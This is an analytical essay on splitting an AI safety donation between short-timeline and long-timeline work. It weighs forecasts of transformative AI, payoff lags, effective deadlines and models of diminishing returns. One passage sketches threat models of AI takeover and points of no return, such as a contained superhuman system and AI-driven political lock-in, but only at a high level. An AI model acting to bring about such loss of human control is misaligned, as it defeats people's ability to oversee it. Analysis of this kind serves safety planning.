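# Splitting an AI safety budget between short-timeline and long-timeline work

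## What the donor has to decide

AI safety is research, policy work and institution-building to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies all fund this work. The projects philanthropists can fund differ greatly in how soon they help. A team that tests a new model for dangerous abilities can report its findings within weeks. A grant for a student's doctorate produces an independent researcher after about five years, and a grant that helps found an academic field may take even longer to produce results.

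The best use of a donor's money depends on when advanced AI arrives, which nobody knows. A donor with $10 million for AI safety can spend it now on work that helps soon (such as testing current models), spend it now on work that helps only after years (such as doctoral grants), or save it until the date is clearer. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, the students on those grants will still be in training. If it arrives in 2045, a test report on a 2026 model will be of only historical interest, and a donor who paid only for tests will have missed the chance to start something with two decades to grow.

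Many people will soon face this choice. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also matches the shares its employees donate. Many of those employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so they have a few months to think. Professional grantmakers have not settled the matter either. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) listed unresolved problems for a strategy meeting. The first is the chance that AI companies lose some 80 per cent of their value within two years, which would hurt any donor who saves in AI shares.

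### Arrival dates and payoff lags

*Transformative AI* here means AI able to change civilisation as much as doubling the rate of scientific progress would. A system that let the world make twenty years' worth of discoveries in ten would qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out this threshold in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. He chose this threshold because such a change is likely to seriously disrupt plans that have not yet produced results, so most plans need to produce them before it happens.

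*Timelines* are a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. Ord's has a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent range from three years to a hundred. For convenience, analysts usually split the distribution into two scenarios at a stated cut-off date. *Early arrival*, or "short timelines", means that transformative AI comes before the cut-off, and *late arrival*, or "long timelines", means that it comes after. With a cut-off at the end of 2031, arrival in 2029 is early and arrival in 2040 is late. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put the cut-off twenty years out, called the choice somewhat arbitrary, and pointed out that a different date would not change the structure of the analysis.

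The *payoff lag* of a piece of work is the time between paying for it and its first useful effect on AI risk. Ord gives the example of a book, which needs about five years because the author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it, and after publication readers need a year or more to act on it. *Short-lag work* has a lag of up to about two years, and *long-lag work* has a lag of about five years or more. Testing a current model is short-lag work. Ord's list of work that takes a number of years to become useful includes doctorates, new organisations, foundational research and the training of students.

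If timelines are broad, a long wait for results reduces the value of work less than one might expect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within the next five years at about 1 in 5, so a book begun today keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have had with no deadline. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. This guess is about careers and projects in general, and it rests on the observation that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best.

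### How long the effect lasts

Whether a grant suits early or late arrival depends on its durability as well as its lag, the time before its effect begins. *Durability* is how long the effect lasts before it becomes obsolete or someone reverses it. A safety test of a particular model loses most of its use when the company replaces the model, perhaps a year later. A statute that obliges companies to run such tests might take effect within two years of the first grant to its advocates and remain in force for decades.

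If work has a lag of *g* years and a durability of *d* years, its effect runs from year *g* to year *g + d*, and it helps if the critical period falls inside that window. If a model test has a lag of three months and a durability of one year, it helps only if the critical period comes within about fifteen months. A law with a lag of two years and a durability of twenty covers years two to twenty-two, which includes a good part of early arrival and much of late arrival. For work to be useful only under early arrival, it must both take effect soon and fade soon.

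Here are six common kinds of grant, rated on the two scales. The figures are rough judgements about typical cases, and a donor can correct them using programme records.

| Kind of work | Payoff lag | Durability | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of current models | Weeks to months | About a year | The company replaces the model |
| Advice to AI companies | Months | One to three years | New managers or a new policy |
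| Legislation | One to three years | Decades | Repeal, or technology that the law's definitions miss |
| Fellowships (short research training) | One to three years | A career | The fellow leaves the field |
| Doctoral funding | Five to seven years | A career | The researcher leaves the field |
| Academic field-building | About ten years | Decades | The field loses funding or drifts to other questions |

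The work in every row except the first two is durable, with lags from about one year to about ten. No row combines a long lag with a short useful life. Funding work of that kind, such as a five-year study of the quirks of one 2026 model, would clearly be a mistake.

The window alone does not determine which grant is best. Legislation looks attractive on both scales, but if the bill fails, the money has bought little. A grant's effects can also outlast its first product. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that direct work aimed at early arrival also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AI turns out to be further off. For example, the people who learned to write the test report may stay in the field for thirty years, though the report itself lasts only one.

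### Probability times leverage

A donor needs to know how likely each arrival scenario is and how much good each grant would do if that scenario happened. *Leverage* is the good that a unit of money does in a given scenario. Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development, which is a different threshold from Ord's. If it comes by the end of 2027, detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques look most valuable. If it comes in 2035 or 2045, outreach to students becomes more valuable, as does support for politicians in junior offices, who have time to rise. Building an AI safety community in China also becomes more valuable, because it takes a long time and because China is then more likely to matter.

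Leverage depends heavily on neglectedness and diminishing returns, among other things. *Neglectedness* is how little money and labour others will have put into a problem by the time a solution is needed. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, considered dipping into savings because billions of dollars from Anthropic staff might soon reach the same causes, so a gift made before then would go to projects with less funding. *Diminishing returns* means that each additional dollar achieves less as total spending on a problem rises. For example, the first outside team to test a model may find its worst flaws, while a tenth team will mostly find the same ones. If advanced AI arrives early, others will have less time to contribute, so each dollar aimed at that scenario tends to add to a smaller total.

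*Nearsightedness* is the value that early work loses because people don't yet know what the later problem will look like. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, Ord gave the example of someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learns that a different part of the problem mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Nearsightedness most reduces the value of technical research for a distant date. It has much less effect on the value of money, trained people and political influence, which can be redirected to whatever turns out to matter. This is why so much of the work that is slow to produce results consists of building up people and institutions. Some of that work also has to start early because its stages must happen one after another, though Ord was less certain of this point than of his others.

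The decision rule multiplies the two quantities. Cotton-Barratt gave an early version, in which the value of a little extra work on a scenario is the probability of facing that scenario times the chance that the extra work solves the problem it poses. There, each effort belongs to one scenario. A law or a fellowship can help in both, so the donor has to add the scenarios up:

value of a grant = P(early) × leverage if early + P(late) × leverage if late

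Some invented numbers show how the rule behaves. The units of leverage are arbitrary, and only the comparison between rows matters.

| Use of $1 million | Leverage if early | Leverage if late | Value if P(early) is 30% | Value if P(early) is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of current models | 10 | 1 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Legislation | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Doctoral funding | 0 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Doctorates rank first and testing last if the probability of early arrival is 30 per cent, but the order is reversed at 40 per cent. Informed people disagree by well over ten points, so a donor with these leverage figures would make little progress by arguing about dates alone. The leverage figures matter just as much. If doctoral funding did half as much good under late arrival, it would come last in both columns.

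With the leverage figures fixed, the donor following the rule would put the whole $10 million into the top row, rather than give early arrival 30 per cent of the money because it has a 30 per cent chance. A split makes sense when returns diminish, so that each million spent on doctorates makes the next one worth less, until some other grant becomes a better use of the money. How soon that happens depends on the size of the niche. Ten million dollars could exhaust the supply of good supervisors in a small specialism, but would hardly change the value of the next dollar in a large and well-funded area. For a donor of this size, what others already fund may matter more than the balance within the donor's own budget.

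The same rule applies to saving. Saving has low leverage if AI arrives early and the critical period comes before the donor has spent anything. If AI arrives late, the leverage of saving depends on investment growth and on what still needs funding by then.

### The effective deadline

A lag of five years may be too long even if transformative AI is seven years away, because the last chance to influence events can come before the AI does. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the forecaster Kokotajlo called this moment the point of no return, the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much.

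Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a company has a superhuman system under containment, nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals will build their own before anyone can persuade them to stop. In the second, there is no superhuman system, but weaker AI has spread through the economy and earns so much that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow it down. In the third, AI tools for persuasion have made public debate so tribal that governments will not take the risk seriously. The second example bears most directly on grants, because a campaign for legislation that might have succeeded cheaply a few years earlier cannot succeed by the time the danger is plain.

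The *effective deadline* for a grant is the last date on which its effect can still make a difference, so the payoff lag has to end by then. Using this date instead of the arrival of transformative AI can change an estimate substantially. Ord's estimate for the book compares a five-year lag with the arrival date. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), Ord also treats arrival as the deadline for making AI safe. Suppose that influence runs out two years before arrival. The book is then too late if transformative AI comes within seven years, and the chance of that is higher than 1 in 5.

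Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, gives a recent and rather extreme example of a deadline that falls well before the AI it concerns is expected to arrive. Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence, a higher threshold than transformative AI, is perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down, but the essay's deadline is six to twelve months from November 2026. If the leading company fails to make its systems safe while AI is rapidly improving AI, Jurkovic argues, then in many cases only a pause or a sharp slowdown within that period would avert catastrophe. Jurkovic concludes that most non-technical AI safety work would take too long to have an effect, and that people should switch to persuading AI companies or the state government of California. Someone with Ord's timelines would not accept these dates, but the gap between deadline and arrival does not depend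 on them.

It is debatable how firm such a deadline is. Kokotajlo allowed that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. A later essay, *ai timelines and points of no return* (2025), describes a "soft" version, in which people could still switch off the AI systems but no longer have the political will to do it. One reader objected that political will comes and goes, so a lack of it one year does not prove there will be none the next. This objection is stronger for legislation, where an accident can revive a dead bill, than for testing a model already in use, where a test that arrives after the harm is too late to prevent it.

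Some spending may not have to happen before advanced AI arrives. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss spending philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, and how donors might spend money even after superintelligence exists. They are considering problems other than an AI takeover. A donor who cares most about preventing a takeover has to finish spending before the effective deadline, but one who cares about what follows may still have useful things to buy after it.

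## Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

The donor's decision rule depends on the probability of early arrival, and forecasters disagree widely about it. If "early" means by the end of 2031, Ord's distribution implies a probability of about one in four, and a distribution by Daniel Kokotajlo implies more than one in two. Part of the gap arises because Ord and Kokotajlo are forecasting different things.

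### Forecasts available at the end of 2026

Ord's distribution, which Forethought published in March 2026, has a median of 2038. It puts a 10 per cent chance on arrival before about 2029 and a 10 per cent chance on arrival after about 2126. He means AI that doubles the rate of progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median was the same when he spoke to Wiblin in July, though he said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

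Ord also reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80 per cent range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by US presidential term: 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after, and 24 per cent for everything later. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65 per cent of the probability.

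Larger groups give later dates, or did until recently. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) in April and May. It asked about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such AI comes before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. About 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the forecasting website Metaculus, and in late 2026 their combined estimate was April 2030. One condition, quoted in a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold (*When will the first general AI system be devised*), is that the AI pass as human in a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it.

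The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group's members also put a 35 to 65 per cent chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo is one of them, so his view has moved a long way since Ord described it.

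| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, for Forethought, March 2026 | AI able to take over the world and doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% range: 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports | AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% range: 2027 to after 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beating 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Experts' middle half: 2039 to 2065 |
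| Metaculus, late 2026 | One system that passes several tests | April 2030 | Middle half in an older estimate with nearly the same median: 2026 to 2038 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No single range for the group |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No single range for the group |

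### Why the medians are hard to compare

These milestones could be years apart. The panel's definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in *every* such occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, so slow progress in a single profession could delay the date. Ord suggested to Wiblin that a newly trained superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who still needs between six months and 20 years of experience, depending on the job. One person could therefore expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and the panel's milestone in 2045 without contradiction.

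The date a donor should use depends on what would make the grant useless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several meanings of "timelines", including the development of a particular system, the point at which people drop out of AI research, the point of no return and a visible AI takeover. A donor trying to prevent a takeover needs a forecast of the point of no return, which nobody in the table gives directly. Ord's milestone is the closest, since he chose it as a deadline for having an impact. The panel's milestone could easily come too late to be a useful deadline, because AI might become dangerous well before it can do every lawyer's and accountant's work cheaply.

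The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The panel's dates assume that its milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. This figure is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group made this explicit in August 2026, after discovering that it had never been clear on the point and that some of its members had already been assuming it. A donor who thinks a pause is fairly likely should expect later dates than the group gives.

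### From a forecast to a discount

A forecast matters most to a donor through the discount it puts on long-lag work. If a project has a payoff lag of *L* years, then:

chance that it pays off in time = 1 − P(arrival within *L* years)

Ord's example of a five-year book project has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. A reader who replied to his essay put the chance of full automation of AI research within five years at 50 per cent. If full automation is the deadline, the book keeps half its expected value on that estimate.

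The table applies the formula to four lags, counted from March 2026. Ord's figures for three and five years follow directly from what he published, as does Kokotajlo's for one year. The others are straight-line estimates between the points Ord reports.

| Payoff lag | Value kept under Ord's forecast | Value kept under Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 90% |
| 3 years | 90% | 70% |
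| 5 years | 80% | 46% |
| 10 years | 59% | 27% |

A donor choosing between two grants needs the ratio of their discounts. Under Ord's forecast, a ten-year project has to do about 1.6 times as much good as a one-year project to be worth the same money (97 divided by 59). Under Kokotajlo's, it has to do about 3.3 times as much. I expect these ratios are lower than most people would guess from the argument over dates, and some long-lag work may exceed even the higher one. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, is an extreme case. Ord and Will MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

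The formula favours long-lag work in one respect, because it counts a project at full value even if the project has its effect only the day before AI arrives. If influence ends two years before arrival, as in the earlier example of an effective deadline, a book that takes five years is useful only if AI is at least seven years away. The book then keeps about 71 per cent of its value under Ord's forecast and about 37 per cent under Kokotajlo's.

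If the AI Futures Project's latest figures are right, even work that produces results quickly loses much of its expected value. With a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, a one-year project begun in December 2026 would keep only 35 to 65 per cent of its value. A ten-year project would keep very little unless someone slowed AI development. At the other extreme, the expert panel's figures imply only about a 20 per cent chance of the panel's milestone by 2039, so a ten-year project would keep more than 80 per cent.

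### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed experts calls for a broad distribution, one that gives real weight to both early and late dates. He thinks trying to work out which forecaster is right is the wrong approach for most people. Someone with a narrow range would have to think it very unlikely that some equally capable people see things more clearly, though this happens about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

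He adds that most of the experts already have broad distributions. Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect transformative AI soon, had an 80 per cent range more than 20 years wide. In a set of leading estimates from 2023, every 80 per cent range was at least 50 years wide. People tend to hear the median and forget the rest, so two experts whose distributions largely overlap can sound as if they strongly disagree.

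Ord suggests that mixing several experts' forecasts is a reasonable approach for a donor. An equal mix of the two columns above would leave a five-year project with 63 per cent of its value. This mix is a little improper because the two men forecast different milestones. Some of the disagreement that Ord relies on would disappear if everyone forecast the same event, but probably not most of it. In 2023 Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, all forecast when AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, and their medians still differed widely.

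A more serious problem is that the argument treats experts as equally reliable, although their recent records differ. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other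 important open problems.

This is a good reason to give the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050 less weight. It is a weaker reason to trust any narrow range, because Todd scored forecasts of test results, revenue and similar measures over a short period. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and such effects are closer to what would make AI transformative.

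### Could the evidence of 2026 justify a narrower range?

The best case for narrowing the forecasts comes from inside the AI companies. Anthropic has surveyed its employees about how much AI speeds up their coding, and according to the AI Futures Project, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The group thinks the employees probably overestimate the effect. But unless they now overestimate it much more than they used to, the true speed-up is also growing fast.

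Growth of this kind makes it hard to believe that AI will be of little help to AI researchers for the next decade. Forecasters who expected transformative AI to arrive late because of that belief should move their dates earlier. However, faster coding will change civilisation only if it speeds up research overall, that research produces AI that outperforms people outside research too, and that AI is widely adopted around the world.

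METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, studied whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues report that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which they translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the report, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

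Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI labour explains so much of the speed-up in progress. When researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. In the model Tadepalli uses, AI that makes each researcher seven times faster speeds up progress about 1.6-fold. If researchers were that much faster, he calculates, Anthropic would rather fire 98 per cent of them than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up per researcher of about 1.3 times and overall progress only 10 to 12 per cent faster, though he thinks the true speed-up is a little higher.

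I think this is a good reason to doubt the 1.7 figure, though it compares staff at two different companies. Tadepalli's other objection matters more for the width of the distribution. People who forecast late dates often accept that AI will automate AI research but expect the delay to come afterwards, for instance because data from other fields is slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about this later stage. Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*, shifting strongly towards expecting AI research to be automated soon but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion to follow from it.

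METR's newer tests also suggest that some abilities lag behind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI intensively on work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but this is much harder for choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm. This gap could close quickly, as others have, but nobody has yet shown that it will.

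The forecasters' own revisions are another reason for caution. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group compared three methods of forecasting it, based on programmers' productivity, company revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The methods gave similar dates, and the group became somewhat more confident. METR's report came out less than three months later. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the one in that report by November.

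The group's members have not converged either. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's predictions were no closer together, even though Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Lifland replied that the ratio between their dates was a poor measure of how differently they should act, but agreed that the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning. Since November, however, both have expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Much of this new agreement comes from reading the same METR report, so it is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

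For these reasons, I think the evidence of 2026 justifies moving a good deal of probability into the next two or three years while keeping a long tail of late dates. Narrowing that range would take evidence about the later steps, such as METR's staff beginning to find AI-designed tests useful, or progress speeding up in fields where a computer can't check the answers. It would also help if single reports stopped moving forecasts so much.

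Forecasts have settled little so far, which matters to a donor who is holding money until the date becomes clearer. The estimate for Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was April 2030 when about 1,500 people had answered. By October 2025 it had moved to October 2033. A copy of the page saved by the Longterm Wiki in March 2026 shows September 2032, and by late 2026 the estimate was back at April 2030. A donor who waited throughout would have the same estimate as at the start, but less time left before that date. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when it will be too late for all but the bluntest responses.

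### Where the money does more good

Even a perfect forecast would give a donor only the probability of each scenario, with no information about leverage. Ord observes that some people stress early dates because so much is at stake if they are right, while others stress late dates because they are more likely. Under his own probability distribution, both groups have a point. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by working somewhat more on early arrival than its probability alone would suggest; how much more depends on leverage.

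A forecast date also doesn't specify what the world will look like when AI arrives. In 2028 the president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be much the same as now. By 2035, Ord suggests, a financial bubble might have put today's leading AI companies out of business, China might be making its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. A donor therefore can't judge the value of a grant to a present-day company or political ally from the probability of arrival in 2035 alone.

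With the invented leverage figures from the earlier example, doctoral funding ranks first under Ord's forecast, which gives a one-in-four chance of arrival by the end of 2031. Testing of current models ranks first under Kokotajlo's, which gives about 57 per cent. But if testing did only half as much good under early arrival as the example assumes, legislation would rank first under Kokotajlo's forecast, so the ranking depends on the leverage figures as well as the dates.

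## Models of diminishing returns to early and late work

The earlier examples used invented leverage figures. In the 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave a way to estimate relative leverage from guesses about how much work other people will do before AI arrives. His two models give opposite answers. In the first, work done today has no effect on how much others do later, and money aimed at early arrival does about three times as much good as money aimed at late arrival. In the second, work done today attracts more work later, and money aimed at late arrival does about one and a half times as much good.

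### Why each doubling of the money counts the same

Both models assume that returns diminish in a particular way. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt imagines a problem that people solve once their total spending reaches some amount, with nothing to show for it before then. Nobody knows the amount, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose it lies between a lower bound *x* and an upper bound *y*, with equal probability for each tenfold step in between. Then:

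chance of success with total spending *z* = log(*z* / *x*) / log(*y* / *x*)

For example, suppose that making advanced AI safe costs between $10 million and $10 billion, and that the cost is equally likely to fall in each of the three tenfold ranges between those figures. Total spending of $100 million then gives a one-in-three chance of success, and $1 billion gives a two-in-three chance. Each doubling adds about 10 percentage points, whether from $100 million to $200 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

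The value of one more dollar is therefore proportional to 1/*z*, which quantifies neglectedness. A $10 million gift raises the chance of success by 1.4 percentage points if others spend $100 million, but by only 0.14 points if they spend $1 billion.

Few real problems are all-or-nothing, but fields that contain many smaller problems can show the same pattern. Cotton-Barratt argues this in a companion essay, assuming that the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, that hard ones are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each doubling of their resources brings roughly the same benefit. The pattern can break down early or late in a field's development.

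*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the more uncertain a problem's difficulty is, the less likely any one gift is to be decisive. If the cost could lie anywhere between $1 million and $100 billion, the same $10 million on top of $100 million would add only 0.8 percentage points to the chance of success. This matters a good deal when comparing AI safety with other causes, but less when choosing between early and late arrival, because both problems are of very uncertain difficulty. Cotton-Barratt calculates that even if one difficulty ranged over six orders of magnitude and the other over three, the comparison would change by at most a factor of two.

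### If today's work has no effect on later work

Cotton-Barratt defined early arrival as roughly human-level AI within 20 years and late arrival as the same thing 20 to 70 years away. In the direct-work model, a donor's money adds to the total and changes nobody else's plans. The chance that an extra dollar solves the problem is then proportional to the relevance of the work divided by the total that everyone will have spent by the time AI arrives. Relevance is how useful the work is compared with work done just before the solution is needed, so nearsightedness lowers it. Multiplying by the probability of each scenario and dividing one result by the other gives:

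value of early work / value of late work = P(early) / P(late) × relevance of early work / relevance of late work × total work on late arrival / total work on early arrival

The ratio of totals in the last term is inverted relative to the other two terms because a larger total makes each dollar worth less. Researchers at the institute gave estimates of these three ratios and a fourth that the growth model needs.

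| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 8, after a discussion | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 5, without discussion | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, late to early | 5, without discussion | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late to early | 5, without discussion | 1 to 10 | 3 |

The median estimates give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 in favour of early arrival. The researchers thought late arrival was four to five times as likely, but they expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work, which outweighs the difference in likelihood.

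These are guesses by a handful of colleagues. Taking the lowest figure in every row gives 0.12, a strong preference for late arrival, and taking the highest gives 153. Probably nobody held either combination of views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could flip a definite preference from one scenario to the other. The report therefore suggests spending more effort on the estimates, since few people had thought about them.

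The model is more useful for finding how likely early arrival must be to justify spending the next dollar on early work. If the late problem will receive ten times as much work and early work is one and a half times as relevant, the threshold is odds of only 1 to 15, or a probability of about 6 per cent. A donor who accepts those two figures can ignore most of the argument about dates and judge only whether the probability is above that threshold.

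### If today's work attracts more work later

Cotton-Barratt himself considers the assumption that today's work has no influence on later work particularly questionable. Researchers train students, and early papers persuade other people that a problem is worth their time. The growth model is at the opposite extreme. In it, work on each problem grows exponentially from what people have already done, so a 1 per cent increase in the total to date makes the total 1 per cent higher at every later date.

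Under logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase is worth the same whether the total is $100 million or $1,000 million. The size of the future total therefore drops out, and only the work already done matters:

value of early work / value of late work = P(early) / P(late) × work already done on late arrival / work already done on early arrival

The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late work is worth about 1.5 times as much as early work.

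Growth reverses the answer because a gift to the late problem has longer to grow. Suppose people have so far spent $10 million on the early problem and $30 million on the late one, and that the totals will reach $100 million and $1,000 million by the time AI arrives. Without growth effects, a $1 million gift adds 1 per cent to the final early total or 0.1 per cent to the final late total. With growth effects, it adds 10 per cent to the early total or 3.3 per cent to the late one. Growth makes the early gift ten times as effective and the late gift 33 times as effective. The growth model also leaves out the early problem's 1.5-fold advantage in relevance. One reason to do so is that most of the resulting work happens later, when people can see the problem better.

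Cotton-Barratt thought that exponential growth over decades was probably unrealistic, and said that assuming it tilts the result towards late arrival. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, expected a movement to grow quickly only until it had reached the people who are easiest to interest, and then to level off. If work on the late problem levels off at $120 million a year, and a gift brings that point forward by one month, the gift adds about $10 million to the final total. This is a good return on a small gift, but it stays the same no matter how many more decades pass before AI arrives.

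Neither model compares direct work for early arrival with recruitment or training for late arrival, which is the choice a donor is most likely to face. The direct-work model can be adapted to do so. If a dollar of direct work on early arrival is worth 3.3 times as much as a dollar of direct work on late arrival, a recruitment or training grant must lead to about $3.30 of later work per dollar to match it. Slightly less would be enough, because the later work will be better targeted.

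Ord's guesses suggest that some grants clear this bar easily. He wrote in the same essay, from 2014, that an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later labour. He told Wiblin in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the July 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, that it is not that uncommon for a slower project to have ten times the impact of the quicker options. But a student who would have entered the field anyway adds nothing to the total, and neither does one who finishes training after the effective deadline. Forethought restated the general argument in January 2026, noting that longer timelines give people more time to increase their resources before the critical period.

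Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and drew modest conclusions. He judged early and late work to be broadly similar in value, so an unusually good opportunity in one often beats a typical opportunity in the other. He thought work on late arrival was useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts, and should be designed with that in mind. The models also weakly support doing more work on early arrival than people were doing in 2015.

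### The same models with newer forecasts

The probability of early arrival has changed more visibly since 2015 than any other input. Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reported it for Forethought, gives a 28 per cent chance of arrival by January 2029, so the ratio of probabilities is 0.28 / 0.72, or 0.39. Ord's own forecast gives about 10 per cent by roughly the same date, for a ratio of 0.11. The table keeps the 2015 medians for the other inputs.

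| Forecast | Probability ratio, early to late | Direct-work model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute researchers, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, arrival by early 2029 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| Kokotajlo, arrival by January 2029 | 0.39 | 5.8 | 1.2 |

Figures above 1 favour early arrival. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, both models now give figures above 1, though the growth model's is only slightly above. Under Ord's forecast, one model's figure is still above 1 and the other's is below.

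The new rows mix old and new inputs, and the cut-off is now about two years away instead of twenty. The researchers who expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work as the early one were comparing the first twenty years with the following fifty. With only two years to work on the early problem, the ratio could now be much larger than ten, which would strengthen the direct-work case for focusing on early arrival.

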